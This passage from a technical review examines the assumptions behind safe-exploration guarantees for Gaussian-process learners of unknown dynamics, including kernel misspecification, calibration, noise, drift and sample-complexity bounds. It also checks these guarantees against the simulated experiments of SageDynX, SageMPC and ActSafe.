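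Some authors recommend universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorems must still account for the approximation error. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) restates a result by Bogunovic and Krause for a function that differs from a member of the RKHS by at most $\rho$ everywhere. The band must then be wider, and the regret bound gains a term that grows linearly with time, so the bound no longer shows that the average loss goes to zero.

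The effect on a sample count can be severe. After $n$ measurements, errors of size $\rho$ can shift the GP's mean by up to $\rho\sqrt n\,\sigma_n/\sigma$, so $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ has to grow by $\rho\sqrt n/\sigma$. The function itself can differ by a further $\rho$. In the disc example with the wider of the two earlier bands, the counting argument gave a limit of 138,500 measurements for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For $\rho = 0.001$ the limit rises to about 930,000, and for $\rho = 0.002$ the argument gives no limit, although this error is 50 times smaller than $\varepsilon$. This sensitivity comes mostly from the proof, which assumes that all the errors push the estimate in the worst direction.

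The same analysis applies to a missing feature. If an engineer models gravity's effect on the pendulum with $q$ instead of $\sin q$, $\rho$ is about 0.08 for swings of up to one radian. The engineer can detect this from data, because the prediction errors at large angles stay bigger than the noise however many measurements the learner takes.

A learner could also try to work out the right kernel as it goes, but Liu (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, proves that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret in two RKHSs of different smoothness at once. Choosing the rougher kernel is the cautious option. Suppose the pendulum's dynamics are smooth enough for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 9/2$. With $\nu = 5/2$ the assumption still holds for a suitable $B$, but the sample count with growing regularisation scales as $\varepsilon^{-4.4}$ instead of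 $\varepsilon^{-3.3}$.

### Does online calibration restore the guarantee?

If users can't choose a kernel and $B$ with confidence, they can at least compare the model's uncertainty with its actual errors. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) include this check in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. They assume a known linear model and learn the non-linear remainder with a GP. At each step, the controller looks for an input that makes a stability measure decrease for every error within the GP's uncertainty band.

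To calibrate the band, they set aside validation data and find a factor $c \ge 1$ for which at least 95% of the validation points lie within $1.96\sqrt c\,\sigma_n$ of the mean. The controller then uses $\sqrt c\,\sigma_n$ in place of $\sigma_n$. They state that this preserves the guarantee if the validation data are separate and $c$ changes only between runs. However, their algorithm has an optional step that updates $c$ during a run, which breaks the second condition.

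Even with both conditions met, calibration preserves the guarantee only in a weak sense. The theorem assumes that the original band contains the truth. If it does, widening the band by $\sqrt c$ does no harm. If it doesn't, 95% coverage of validation points doesn't repair it, for two reasons:

- One point in twenty may still lie outside. The controller uses a larger multiplier than 1.96, about 2.80 in a simulation of three connected water tanks. With normally distributed errors, about 0.5% of steps would still fall outside, or around ten in a run of 2,000 steps.
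- The validation points come from places the system has already visited, but exploration leads to places where the model has little data and may be much more overconfident.

In a two-dimensional simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points during the first three iterations, and 100% from the fourth. The system still violated no constraint in any iteration, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that a band is valid. In a simulated comparison of kernels, coverage was 34% for the RBF kernel, 74.5% for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, and 100% for a quadratic kernel, which matched the true function.

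Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on well-calibrated uncertainty and that their guarantee applies to single steps. Keeping the total failure probability below 5% over 2,000 steps would allow each step a failure probability of only 0.0025%, which is far too small to verify with a validation set. The controller may also relax its safety condition at a penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover steps where it does so. Checking calibration is still useful because it can reveal an overconfident model, but it doesn't replace the assumptions about the kernel and $B$.

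### Lipschitz constants and drift

SageDynX uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far the real trajectory can deviate from the planned one. Prajapat and colleagues point out that smooth kernels make the dynamics Lipschitz. A valid $B$ would therefore give a valid Lipschitz constant $L$, but this $L$ may be much too large, and the bounds grow quickly with it. If $L$ is too small, the planned margins are too narrow. Data also give only a lower bound on $L$, which is the steepest slope between two measured points. A system with impacts may have no finite $L$.

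All the theorems for unknown dynamics also assume that the dynamics don't change over time, but batteries drain and tyres wear. Suppose that, in the regression with one unknown number $\theta$ and noise of scale 0.1, $\theta$ rises by 0.00001 per step. After 10,000 steps the usual error bound is 0.0027, but the average of all the data lags behind the current value by 0.05. Discarding old data reduces the lag but increases the effect of noise. The best compromise is to keep about 900 measurements, which gives an error bound of 0.014, so this method can never guarantee an error of 0.01, however long the learner collects data. Comparing predictions with recent measurements can reveal drift, but usually only after it has exceeded the noise.

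### Noise and incomplete measurements

Engineers can estimate the typical size of the noise from repeated measurements, but they may miss rare large disturbances. If a drone meets no gust above the assumed bound in 10,000 independent steps, the probability of such a gust could still be 0.0003 per step (at 95% confidence), or about one every three minutes at 0.05 seconds per step. The martingale argument also requires the noise to have mean zero given the past, and this fails when gusts last longer than one step. The learner can treat a constant wind as part of $f$, but a changing wind would have to be part of the state.

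If the noise has a reliable bound, the learner doesn't need to assume anything about the noise distribution. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) derive a tight band for this case that holds with certainty and covers several outputs at once (*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*). LoSBO can use noise bounds that vary with time and location.

The theorems also assume that the learner observes the whole state. Suppose the pendulum has only an angle sensor, with an error of 0.001 radians. Velocity estimated from two readings 0.05 seconds apart then has an error of about 0.028 radians per second. Each reading enters two successive velocity estimates with opposite signs, so the errors in the model's input and output are correlated. If there is no friction, typical velocities are 0.1 radians per second, and we ignore gravity and the motor, regressing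 each velocity estimate on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.89 instead of 1. The learner would infer friction that doesn't exist, and more data would not correct this.

One can easily check before learning whether the sensors measure the whole state. Tonini and colleagues allow an estimated state if its error has a known bound, which they add to the safety margin.

### The domain, the seed and the way back

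A bounded domain is one of the easier assumptions to check. The pendulum's angle lies on a circle, and friction and the torque limit bound its velocity. On an unbounded domain, the learner could always find another point far from all its data, and $\gamma_n$ would grow in proportion to $n$. In SageDynX, the state constraints can bound the domain.

Every safety proof starts from the safe seed, so if the seed is wrong, the first action may already cause damage. The seed often comes from a controller that has been in use for a while. If that controller has run 300 times without a failure, its failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided conditions stay the same. The ActSafe experiments start with warm-up data.

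SageDynX needs a region where the agent can stay under every plausible model. Prajapat and colleagues suggest sampling models and finding one Lyapunov function that certifies stability for all of them near a resting point. The plausible models come from the initial confidence band, so this check again depends on $B$.

SageDynX's agent must also be able to steer between any two states in this region, since the next plan may start somewhere other than where the last one ended. Even a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop or turn on the spot, can meet this requirement if its region is a circular flight path, because it can reach any point on the path within one lap. If the assumption fails, the agent can still stay in the region, so it remains safe but may explore less than the theorem guarantees.

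### A better policy that no safe learner can reach

A robot stands on a bank that extends from 0 to 1 metre. From 1 to 2.2 metres there is a ditch, and from 2.2 to 3.2 metres there is a second bank with a much higher reward. Every other position is unsafe. The robot can command hops of up to 1.5 metres in either direction, and it knows that hops of up to 1 metre land exactly where it intends. For longer hops, it considers two models possible:

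- **Strong legs.** Every hop lands where the robot intends.
- **Weak legs.** No hop covers more than 1 metre.

If the legs are strong, the best policy is to walk to the edge and hop 1.2 metres. Only a long hop, meaning one of more than 1 metre, can show which model is right, but no long hop is safe under both models. A long forward hop lands in the ditch from position 0 if the legs are strong, and from anywhere else on the first bank if they are weak. A long backward hop leaves the bank if the legs are strong. A learner that has to be safe under both models therefore never makes a long hop, however many short hops it observes.

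Allowing a small failure probability $\delta$ hardly helps. The data are the same under both models until the first long hop, so the learner is equally likely to try that hop under either model. If its failure probability is at most $\delta$ under the weak-legs model, it reaches the second bank safely under the strong-legs model with probability at most $\delta$.

The robot needs either information from elsewhere, such as from practising long hops on an open floor, or a stronger assumption. For example, the RKHS of the RBF kernel excludes the weak-legs model, because the distance covered in that model has a kink at 1 metre. With a suitable $B$, a learner might then certify the long hop from short ones alone, but its safety would depend entirely on the kernel.

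Prajapat and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing SageDynX only with policies that are connected to an already certified one. An engineer generally can't tell in advance whether the best policy is among these, because that depends on the unknown dynamics. The stopping rule, which compares the optimistic and pessimistic values, might also never be met in this example, because the optimistic value would stay high as long as the long hop remains plausible. A practical version should also stop when it finds no informative safe plan.

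### Approximate planning

The theorems assume that a computer can solve difficult planning problems exactly. Real planners only approximate the solutions, and the effect of the error depends on which problem it occurs in.

In optimistic methods such as LC³, a poor plan worsens performance. If the planner's predicted cost is up to $\xi$ above the minimum in every episode, the regret bound grows by $\xi n$, and the average regret may never fall below $\xi$. No safety guarantee is lost, because these methods don't provide one.

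SageDynX's basic exploration algorithm is more tolerant. Prajapat and colleagues note that it can use any plan that meets the safety and information requirements, not just the best one. If the planner finds no such plan, the theorem assumes that none exists, but a local search may have missed one. In that case the agent stops too early. It remains safe and stays within the limit $n^*$, but it may not have learned everything the theorem guarantees.

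Approximating the check over all plausible models puts safety at risk. SageDynX's implementation replaces the infinite set of models with a finite sample and considers only affine policies, in which the input is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Restricting the policies does not compromise safety, but the best affine policy may be worse than the best policy overall. Prajapat and colleagues say that the safety guarantees still hold with sampling. This requires enough samples to cover the true dynamics, and the lemma used for SBSRL can require billions.

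The Gaussian process (GP) may also be an approximation. In the water-tank simulation by Tonini and colleagues, an exact GP took 66.5 seconds per query, too long for a controller that acts every second. A sparse GP, which summarises the data with a few representative points, took about 0.03 seconds. In their two-dimensional example, the exact GP's nominal 95% intervals covered 90% of the test points. A sparse GP with 10 representative points matched this, but with 20 points the coverage fell to 5%. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) offers a sounder way to save time, because its confidence band includes a bound on the approximation error. The method still requires a known $B$, which the paper says is well known to be difficult to obtain.

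## How tight are the bounds, and what do experiments show?

A finite-sample bound can be correct and still be far larger than the number of samples a learner needs. Theorists prove lower bounds to find out how much larger. The bounds discussed so far are upper bounds, which give a number of samples that is enough for some algorithm. A lower bound gives a number of samples below which no algorithm can succeed on every system in a class. If the two numbers are close, the upper bound is tight.

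The earlier example of a linear function $\theta^\top z$ on the unit disc shows how such an argument works. The noise is normal with scale 0.1, and the confidence band must be narrower than 0.1, so its centre may be wrong by at most 0.05. Suppose that $\theta$ is either $0.05\,v$ or $-0.05\,v$ for some direction $v$. A learner this accurate can tell the two cases apart. The average of $n$ measurements at $v$ has standard deviation $0.1/\sqrt n$, so telling them apart with at most a 5% chance of error takes 11 measurements. The disc has two perpendicular directions, so a learner that fixes its measurement points in advance needs at least 22 measurements.

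| Number of measurements | What it means |
|---|---|
| 22 | No method with points fixed in advance can need fewer |
| 48 | Least squares reaches the accuracy with 95% probability |
| 290 | The band from the theorem becomes narrow enough if the learner alternates between two directions |
| 4,200 | Limit from counting information directly |
| 138,500 | Limit $n^*$ as the theorem states it |

The band accounts for the factor of six between 48 and 290, because it has to hold at all times and for adaptively chosen points. Another factor of 14 comes from allowing the learner to measure at the least helpful points the rules permit. The last factor of 33 is an artifact of the proof, which replaces a logarithm with a straight line.

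### Turning dynamics into a bandit problem

Prajapat and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound for non-linear dynamics from an existing result about GP bandits. In a GP bandit problem, which has no dynamics, the learner picks a point $u$, measures $f(u)$ with noise, and tries to find a point where $f$ is close to its maximum. Scarlett and co-authors (2017) proved a lower bound on the number of measurements this takes.

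The reduction has three steps:

1. Take any bandit problem and build a system whose next state ignores the current one, $x(t+1) = f(u(t)) + w(t)$. Let the reward be the state itself, the horizon $H = 2$, and the permitted region so large that the constraints never matter.
2. The expected total reward is then the starting state plus $f(u)$. A policy that earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best one must therefore choose an input whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.
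3. An algorithm that finds such a policy for every system in the class would also solve every bandit problem with the same number of samples, so it can't need fewer samples than the bandit result requires.

SageDynX needs bounded noise, but the bandit result assumes Gaussian noise, so the proof truncates the tails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $n$ Gaussian draws stay within $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)}$, which is $5.8\,\sigma$ for a million draws and $\delta = 0.05$. The proof counts the remaining cases as failures.

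For a function of $d$ variables with RKHS norm at most $B$, any algorithm then needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{d/2}\ \text{(RBF)},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac B\varepsilon\Big)^{d/\nu}\ \text{(Matérn)}.$$

The paper's theorem uses the state dimension in place of $d$. But $f$ depends only on the input in the constructed system, so $d$ should be the input dimension. For a drone with six state coordinates and two inputs, this correction lowers the Matérn exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ from 4.4 to 2.8 when $\nu = 5/2$. A construction in which $f$ also depends on the state would presumably increase $d$ to the joint dimension $D$.

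These rates describe a search for a single bump of height $2\varepsilon$ in a function $f$ that is almost zero everywhere else. The learner has to check every place where the bump might be, and each place takes about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ measurements. The norm bound limits how narrow the bump can be and therefore how many places there are. For $\varepsilon/B = 0.01$ and three variables, the formulas give about 250 places for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, but only about ten for the RBF kernel, whose functions can't change as sharply. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the totals are about 25,000 and 1,000 measurements, ignoring constants.

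### How far apart the two bounds are

For the RBF kernel, Prajapat and colleagues give an upper bound of $\varepsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{2d}$, up to further logarithms, where $d$ is again taken to be the state dimension. They conclude that the exploration strategy is close to optimal for such kernels. The upper and lower bounds match in the power of $\varepsilon$, but the exponent of the logarithm is $2d$ in the upper bound and $d/2$ in the lower. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and three state variables, the logarithmic factors are about 9,500 and 10, so the bounds differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. For eight variables, the factor is about 90 million.

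For Matérn kernels, the powers of $\varepsilon$ also differ. The table gives the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ for $\nu = 5/2$. The two upper bounds come from the earlier counting argument, and the number of variables is the same throughout.

| Variables | Lower bound | Upper bound, growing regularisation | Upper bound, fixed regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 8 |
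| 5 | 4 | 6 | None |

With three variables, halving the error takes at least 9 times as many samples according to the lower bound, and 256 times as many according to the upper bound with fixed regularisation.

Most of the Matérn gap comes from the confidence band, which must hold even when the learner's choices depend on earlier noise. If the learner chose each point by its uncertainty $\sigma_n$ alone, it could work out all its points in advance, and $\beta_n$ would grow only logarithmically. The counting argument would then need only $n/\gamma_n$ to reach the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For Matérn kernels this happens at $n = \varepsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. SageDynX can't choose its points in advance, because noise affects which state comes next and the measured values determine which plans are safe. The reduction therefore doesn't settle whether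 a safe learner of dynamics can reach the rate of the lower bound.

The two bounds also depend on noise very differently, and for accurate sensors this matters more than the logarithms. The lower bound is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.001 divides it by 10,000. The constant in the upper bound is $8H/\ln(1+H\sigma^{-2})$, which for $H = 2$ only falls from 3.0 to 1.1. Direct counting recovers the factor of $\sigma^2$, giving a limit of about $8\sigma^2\beta_n\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma\sqrt{\beta_n}$, so the upper bound's weak dependence on noise comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

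### What the lower bound leaves out

The constructed system has a horizon of two, so the lower bound can't show how the number of samples should grow with $H$. The system also lacks the features that make the upper bound for SageDynX so large, which are error growth along a trajectory, an active safety constraint, and travel time between measurements.

One could try to lengthen the construction by multiplying the state by $L$ at each of $h$ further steps after the first. A loss of $\varepsilon$ at the end then corresponds to a difference of $\varepsilon/L^h$ in $f$, so the factor $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $\sigma^2L^{2h}/\varepsilon^2$. For $h = 18$, this factor is 31 times larger if $L = 1.1$ and about 2 million times larger if $L = 1.5$.

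But the noise from the first step grows by the same factor $L^h$, and a safe learner has to keep this amplified noise inside the permitted region. If that region has size 1, $\sigma L^h$ can be at most about 1, and the new factor is at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The lower bound then no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, so this construction doesn't prove that safe learning needs exponentially many samples, although a better one might.

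### Exploring with a known model

Experiments could show how many samples learners use in practice. Both papers by Prajapat and colleagues include simulations, but neither computes $n^*$ for them.

| Simulated system | What is unknown | Runs | Stand-in for the theoretical band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle robot (SageMPC) | Safety constraint | 40 per task | $\beta_n = 3$ |
| Car among obstacles (SageMPC) | Safety constraint | Three environments shown | $\beta_n = 3$ |
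| Pendulum (SageDynX) | Dynamics | 10 seeds | 50 sampled models |
| Drone (SageDynX) | Dynamics | 10 seeds | 15 sampled models |
| Racing car (SageDynX) | Dynamics | 10 seeds | 15 sampled models |

In the unicycle experiments, Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions of their method for unknown constraints. The basic version returns to its starting point after every measurement, SageMPC replans immediately, and a third version also uses the true Lipschitz constant of the constraint. They ran each version four times in each of ten random environments per task, with measurement noise of only 0.0001. All versions explored everything they safely could, and none violated the constraint. Replanning shortened the exploration, and the Lipschitz constant shortened it further. When the robot only had to reach a goal, restricting measurements to the edge of the safe region helped less, because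 the robot already took most of its measurements there.

The car can't turn on the spot, so it has to plan curved paths. In one environment it found its way through scattered obstacles, and in another it explored almost the whole map to get round a large one. In the third, the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could reach, without having explored the whole map. The environment with the large obstacle took 146 measurements, and the slowest planning problem took 0.26 seconds to solve.

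The paper's text isn't enough to compare 146 exactly with the theorem's $n^*$, because it leaves $\varepsilon$ and the kernel's scale to the published code. But a rough minimum for $n^*$ is easy to calculate. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, each measurement at a completely unfamiliar place gives 9.2 units of information. If the map has room for ten such places, $\gamma_n$ is at least 92 from the tenth measurement on. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n^*$ is then at least 12,000, even with the experiment's small $\beta_n$.

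This difference doesn't prove that the theorem is loose, since $n^*$ has to cover the least favourable constraint function and the car stopped as soon as it had solved its task. The simulations also don't meet the theorem's conditions:

- **Norm bound.** With such small noise, the paper's formula for $\beta_n$ gives 3 only if the norm bound $B$ is about 1.7. The test functions are random draws from a Gaussian process, and for RBF and Matérn kernels such draws almost surely have infinite norm. If a programmer draws the values at 100 grid points and interpolates, the norm is finite but typically about 10.
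- **Shrinking safe sets.** The implementation uses only the current band edges instead of the tightest ones found so far, so a new measurement can remove part of a certified return path.

The absence of violations is also limited evidence of safety. If 40 independent runs are all safe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 7.2% of runs are unsafe. The 40 runs here share ten environments, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still.

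### Learning the dynamics of a drone and a car

The SageDynX experiments are closer to the theorem's setting because the learner has to learn the system's dynamics. In one, a drone with six state coordinates and two propellers has to follow a heart-shaped path in wind. In the other, a car with four state coordinates has to follow a track between two ellipses.

Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with two baselines. One never updated its initial model. The other explored for a fixed time, 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car, before starting the task. They measured regret as the distance, summed over time, from the position of an agent that knew the true dynamics. In the drone and car experiments, SageDynX had roughly a tenth of the baselines' regret and violated no constraints. For the car, computing a control sequence took 32 milliseconds on average, about half the 60-millisecond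 time step. In the pendulum experiment, they tested only the baseline without learning, and SageDynX again had much lower regret.

These results support exploring only where the task requires it, but they provide little evidence about the sample bound. The baseline that explores first doesn't use the theorem's stopping rule. The paper doesn't report how many updates SageDynX made before its stopping rule applied, or which $\varepsilon$ it used. The target on the path also moves at every step, so the reward changes over time, unlike the reward in the theorem.

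The learners also started with a good deal of data. The car had 64 measurements for a model with nine features. The drone had 256 points for 21 features, from a grid with two values for each state and input coordinate. Even so, these points may not have been enough to determine the drone's dynamics. If the two values for its tilt are the ends of the permitted range, $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine of the tilt is zero at every grid point. The data would then contain no information about any term proportional to that sine, and learning such a term would require measurements at tilts where the sine isn't zero.

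### A predicted count for the car

One can estimate $n^*$ for the car by assuming values the paper doesn't give. Suppose the nine features are spread as evenly as possible over the four state coordinates, with $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_c = 0.01$. Let the noise scale be 0.001, equal to the noise bound in the pendulum experiment. The planning horizon is 31 steps, so the constant in the theorem's condition is 14.4.

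This gives $n^* \approx 3.6$ billion model updates. Even if every update took only one step of 0.06 seconds, the car would drive for nearly seven years.

Counting information directly gives a very different answer. Every update includes at least one measurement where the confidence width is 0.01 or more, and with these constants that measurement reveals at least 0.115 units of information. At most about 105 units are available after 900 updates, so the learner has to stop after roughly 900 updates. This is close to the 1,000 steps for which the baseline explored. The agreement is partly luck, because other values for the missing constants would change the figure. But it suggests that much of the gap between theory and experiment comes from one inequality in the proof, at least for models with few features and little noise.

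The directly counted limit still assumes the theoretical band, which after 900 updates extends 9.8 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The experiment replaced this band with 15 random models. At any single point, the highest of 15 normal draws is on average only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50, the number of models in the pendulum experiment, is on average 2.2 above. Prajapat and colleagues say that the sampling approach properly requires tighter constraints, but they left this tightening out and adjusted the number of samples until the approximation looked good.

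The earlier guarantee of 95% for 59 sampled models falls to 94% for 50 models and 82% for 15. It also assumes a policy fixed in advance, whereas the planner chooses its inputs to suit the sampled models, so even these percentages are too high. Ten runs without a violation don't make up for this, since they show only that fewer than 26% of runs are unsafe.

### Does the theorem apply to its own pendulum?

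The paper describes the pendulum in enough detail to check one of the theorem's other conditions. The rod is one metre long, each step lasts 0.015 seconds, each plan has 31 steps, and the uniform noise stays below 0.001. The implementation plans a sequence of inputs without feedback. In the paper's norm, the largest error in any coordinate, the Lipschitz constant is $1 + 9.81\times0.015 \approx 1.147$.

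The condition concerns the margin $\varepsilon$ that policies must keep from every constraint. The permitted angles run from −2.14 to 1.14 radians, so no policy can keep a margin above 1.64. With the pendulum's constants, the required margin stays within this limit only if the Lipschitz constant of the confidence width is below about 0.002. The model's uncertainty would then have to be nearly constant, varying by less than 0.01 over all permitted angles.

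That seems unlikely, because high model uncertainty made the baseline without learning do badly, and uncertainty must be much lower near the 27 initial measurements than far from them. A norm better suited to the pendulum, or a policy with feedback, would relax the condition. But the pendulum as implemented probably lies outside the range where the theorem guarantees any exploration, yet SageDynX learned enough to do the task.

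### ActSafe and the episodic methods

As and colleagues tested two versions of ActSafe. One uses a Gaussian process, the kind of model that the theorem covers, and they report that it explored efficiently and safely. The other controls systems from camera images and builds on methods such as Dreamer, which learns a neural-network model of its environment and plans with it. They claim that this version had significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods on the Safety-Gym and RWRL benchmarks.

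The theorem doesn't explain the results with images. It requires a confidence band that contains the true dynamics at every state and after every episode, and nobody has proved that the neural networks provide one. The experiments also start from warm-up data instead of a safe seed. A reduction in violations is useful in practice, but it comes from comparing algorithms and doesn't test the guarantee.

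Even experiments with the Gaussian process version can't have tested the sample bound. For a system of the pendulum's size, the earlier calculation gave an expansion phase of more than a trillion episodes, even though it assumed very little uncertainty.

The safety guarantee is hard to test too, because it limits the expected cost of each policy and ActSafe may run a policy only once. If a 20-step episode can cost between 0 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires about 600 runs of the same policy to bound its expected cost to within 1 with 95% confidence. A low total cost over many different policies is encouraging, but some of those policies may have exceeded the budget in expectation.

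For the other methods, there is even less basis for comparing the bounds with experiments. The OPAX theorem and the bound of Musavi and colleagues for analytic systems both contain unspecified constants, so no observed number of samples could contradict them. SBSRL needs far fewer sampled models in practice, but that finding concerns computing effort and doesn't test the bound on real episodes.

### What a test of the bound would need

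The SafeOpt experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, which used functions of known norm, comes closest to testing a theorem, but it tested safety rather than the number of samples. A similar test of $n^*$ would use the theoretical band, run the learner until its stopping rule applies, and count the measurements.

The choice of test functions would matter a great deal. Random sums of kernels are usually easy because a learner soon learns their rough shape everywhere. The lower bound suggests harder functions, which are nearly flat except for one narrow bump in a place the learner has no reason to visit early. If learners also stopped long before $n^*$ on those functions, that would be much stronger evidence that the theorem requires more samples than necessary.
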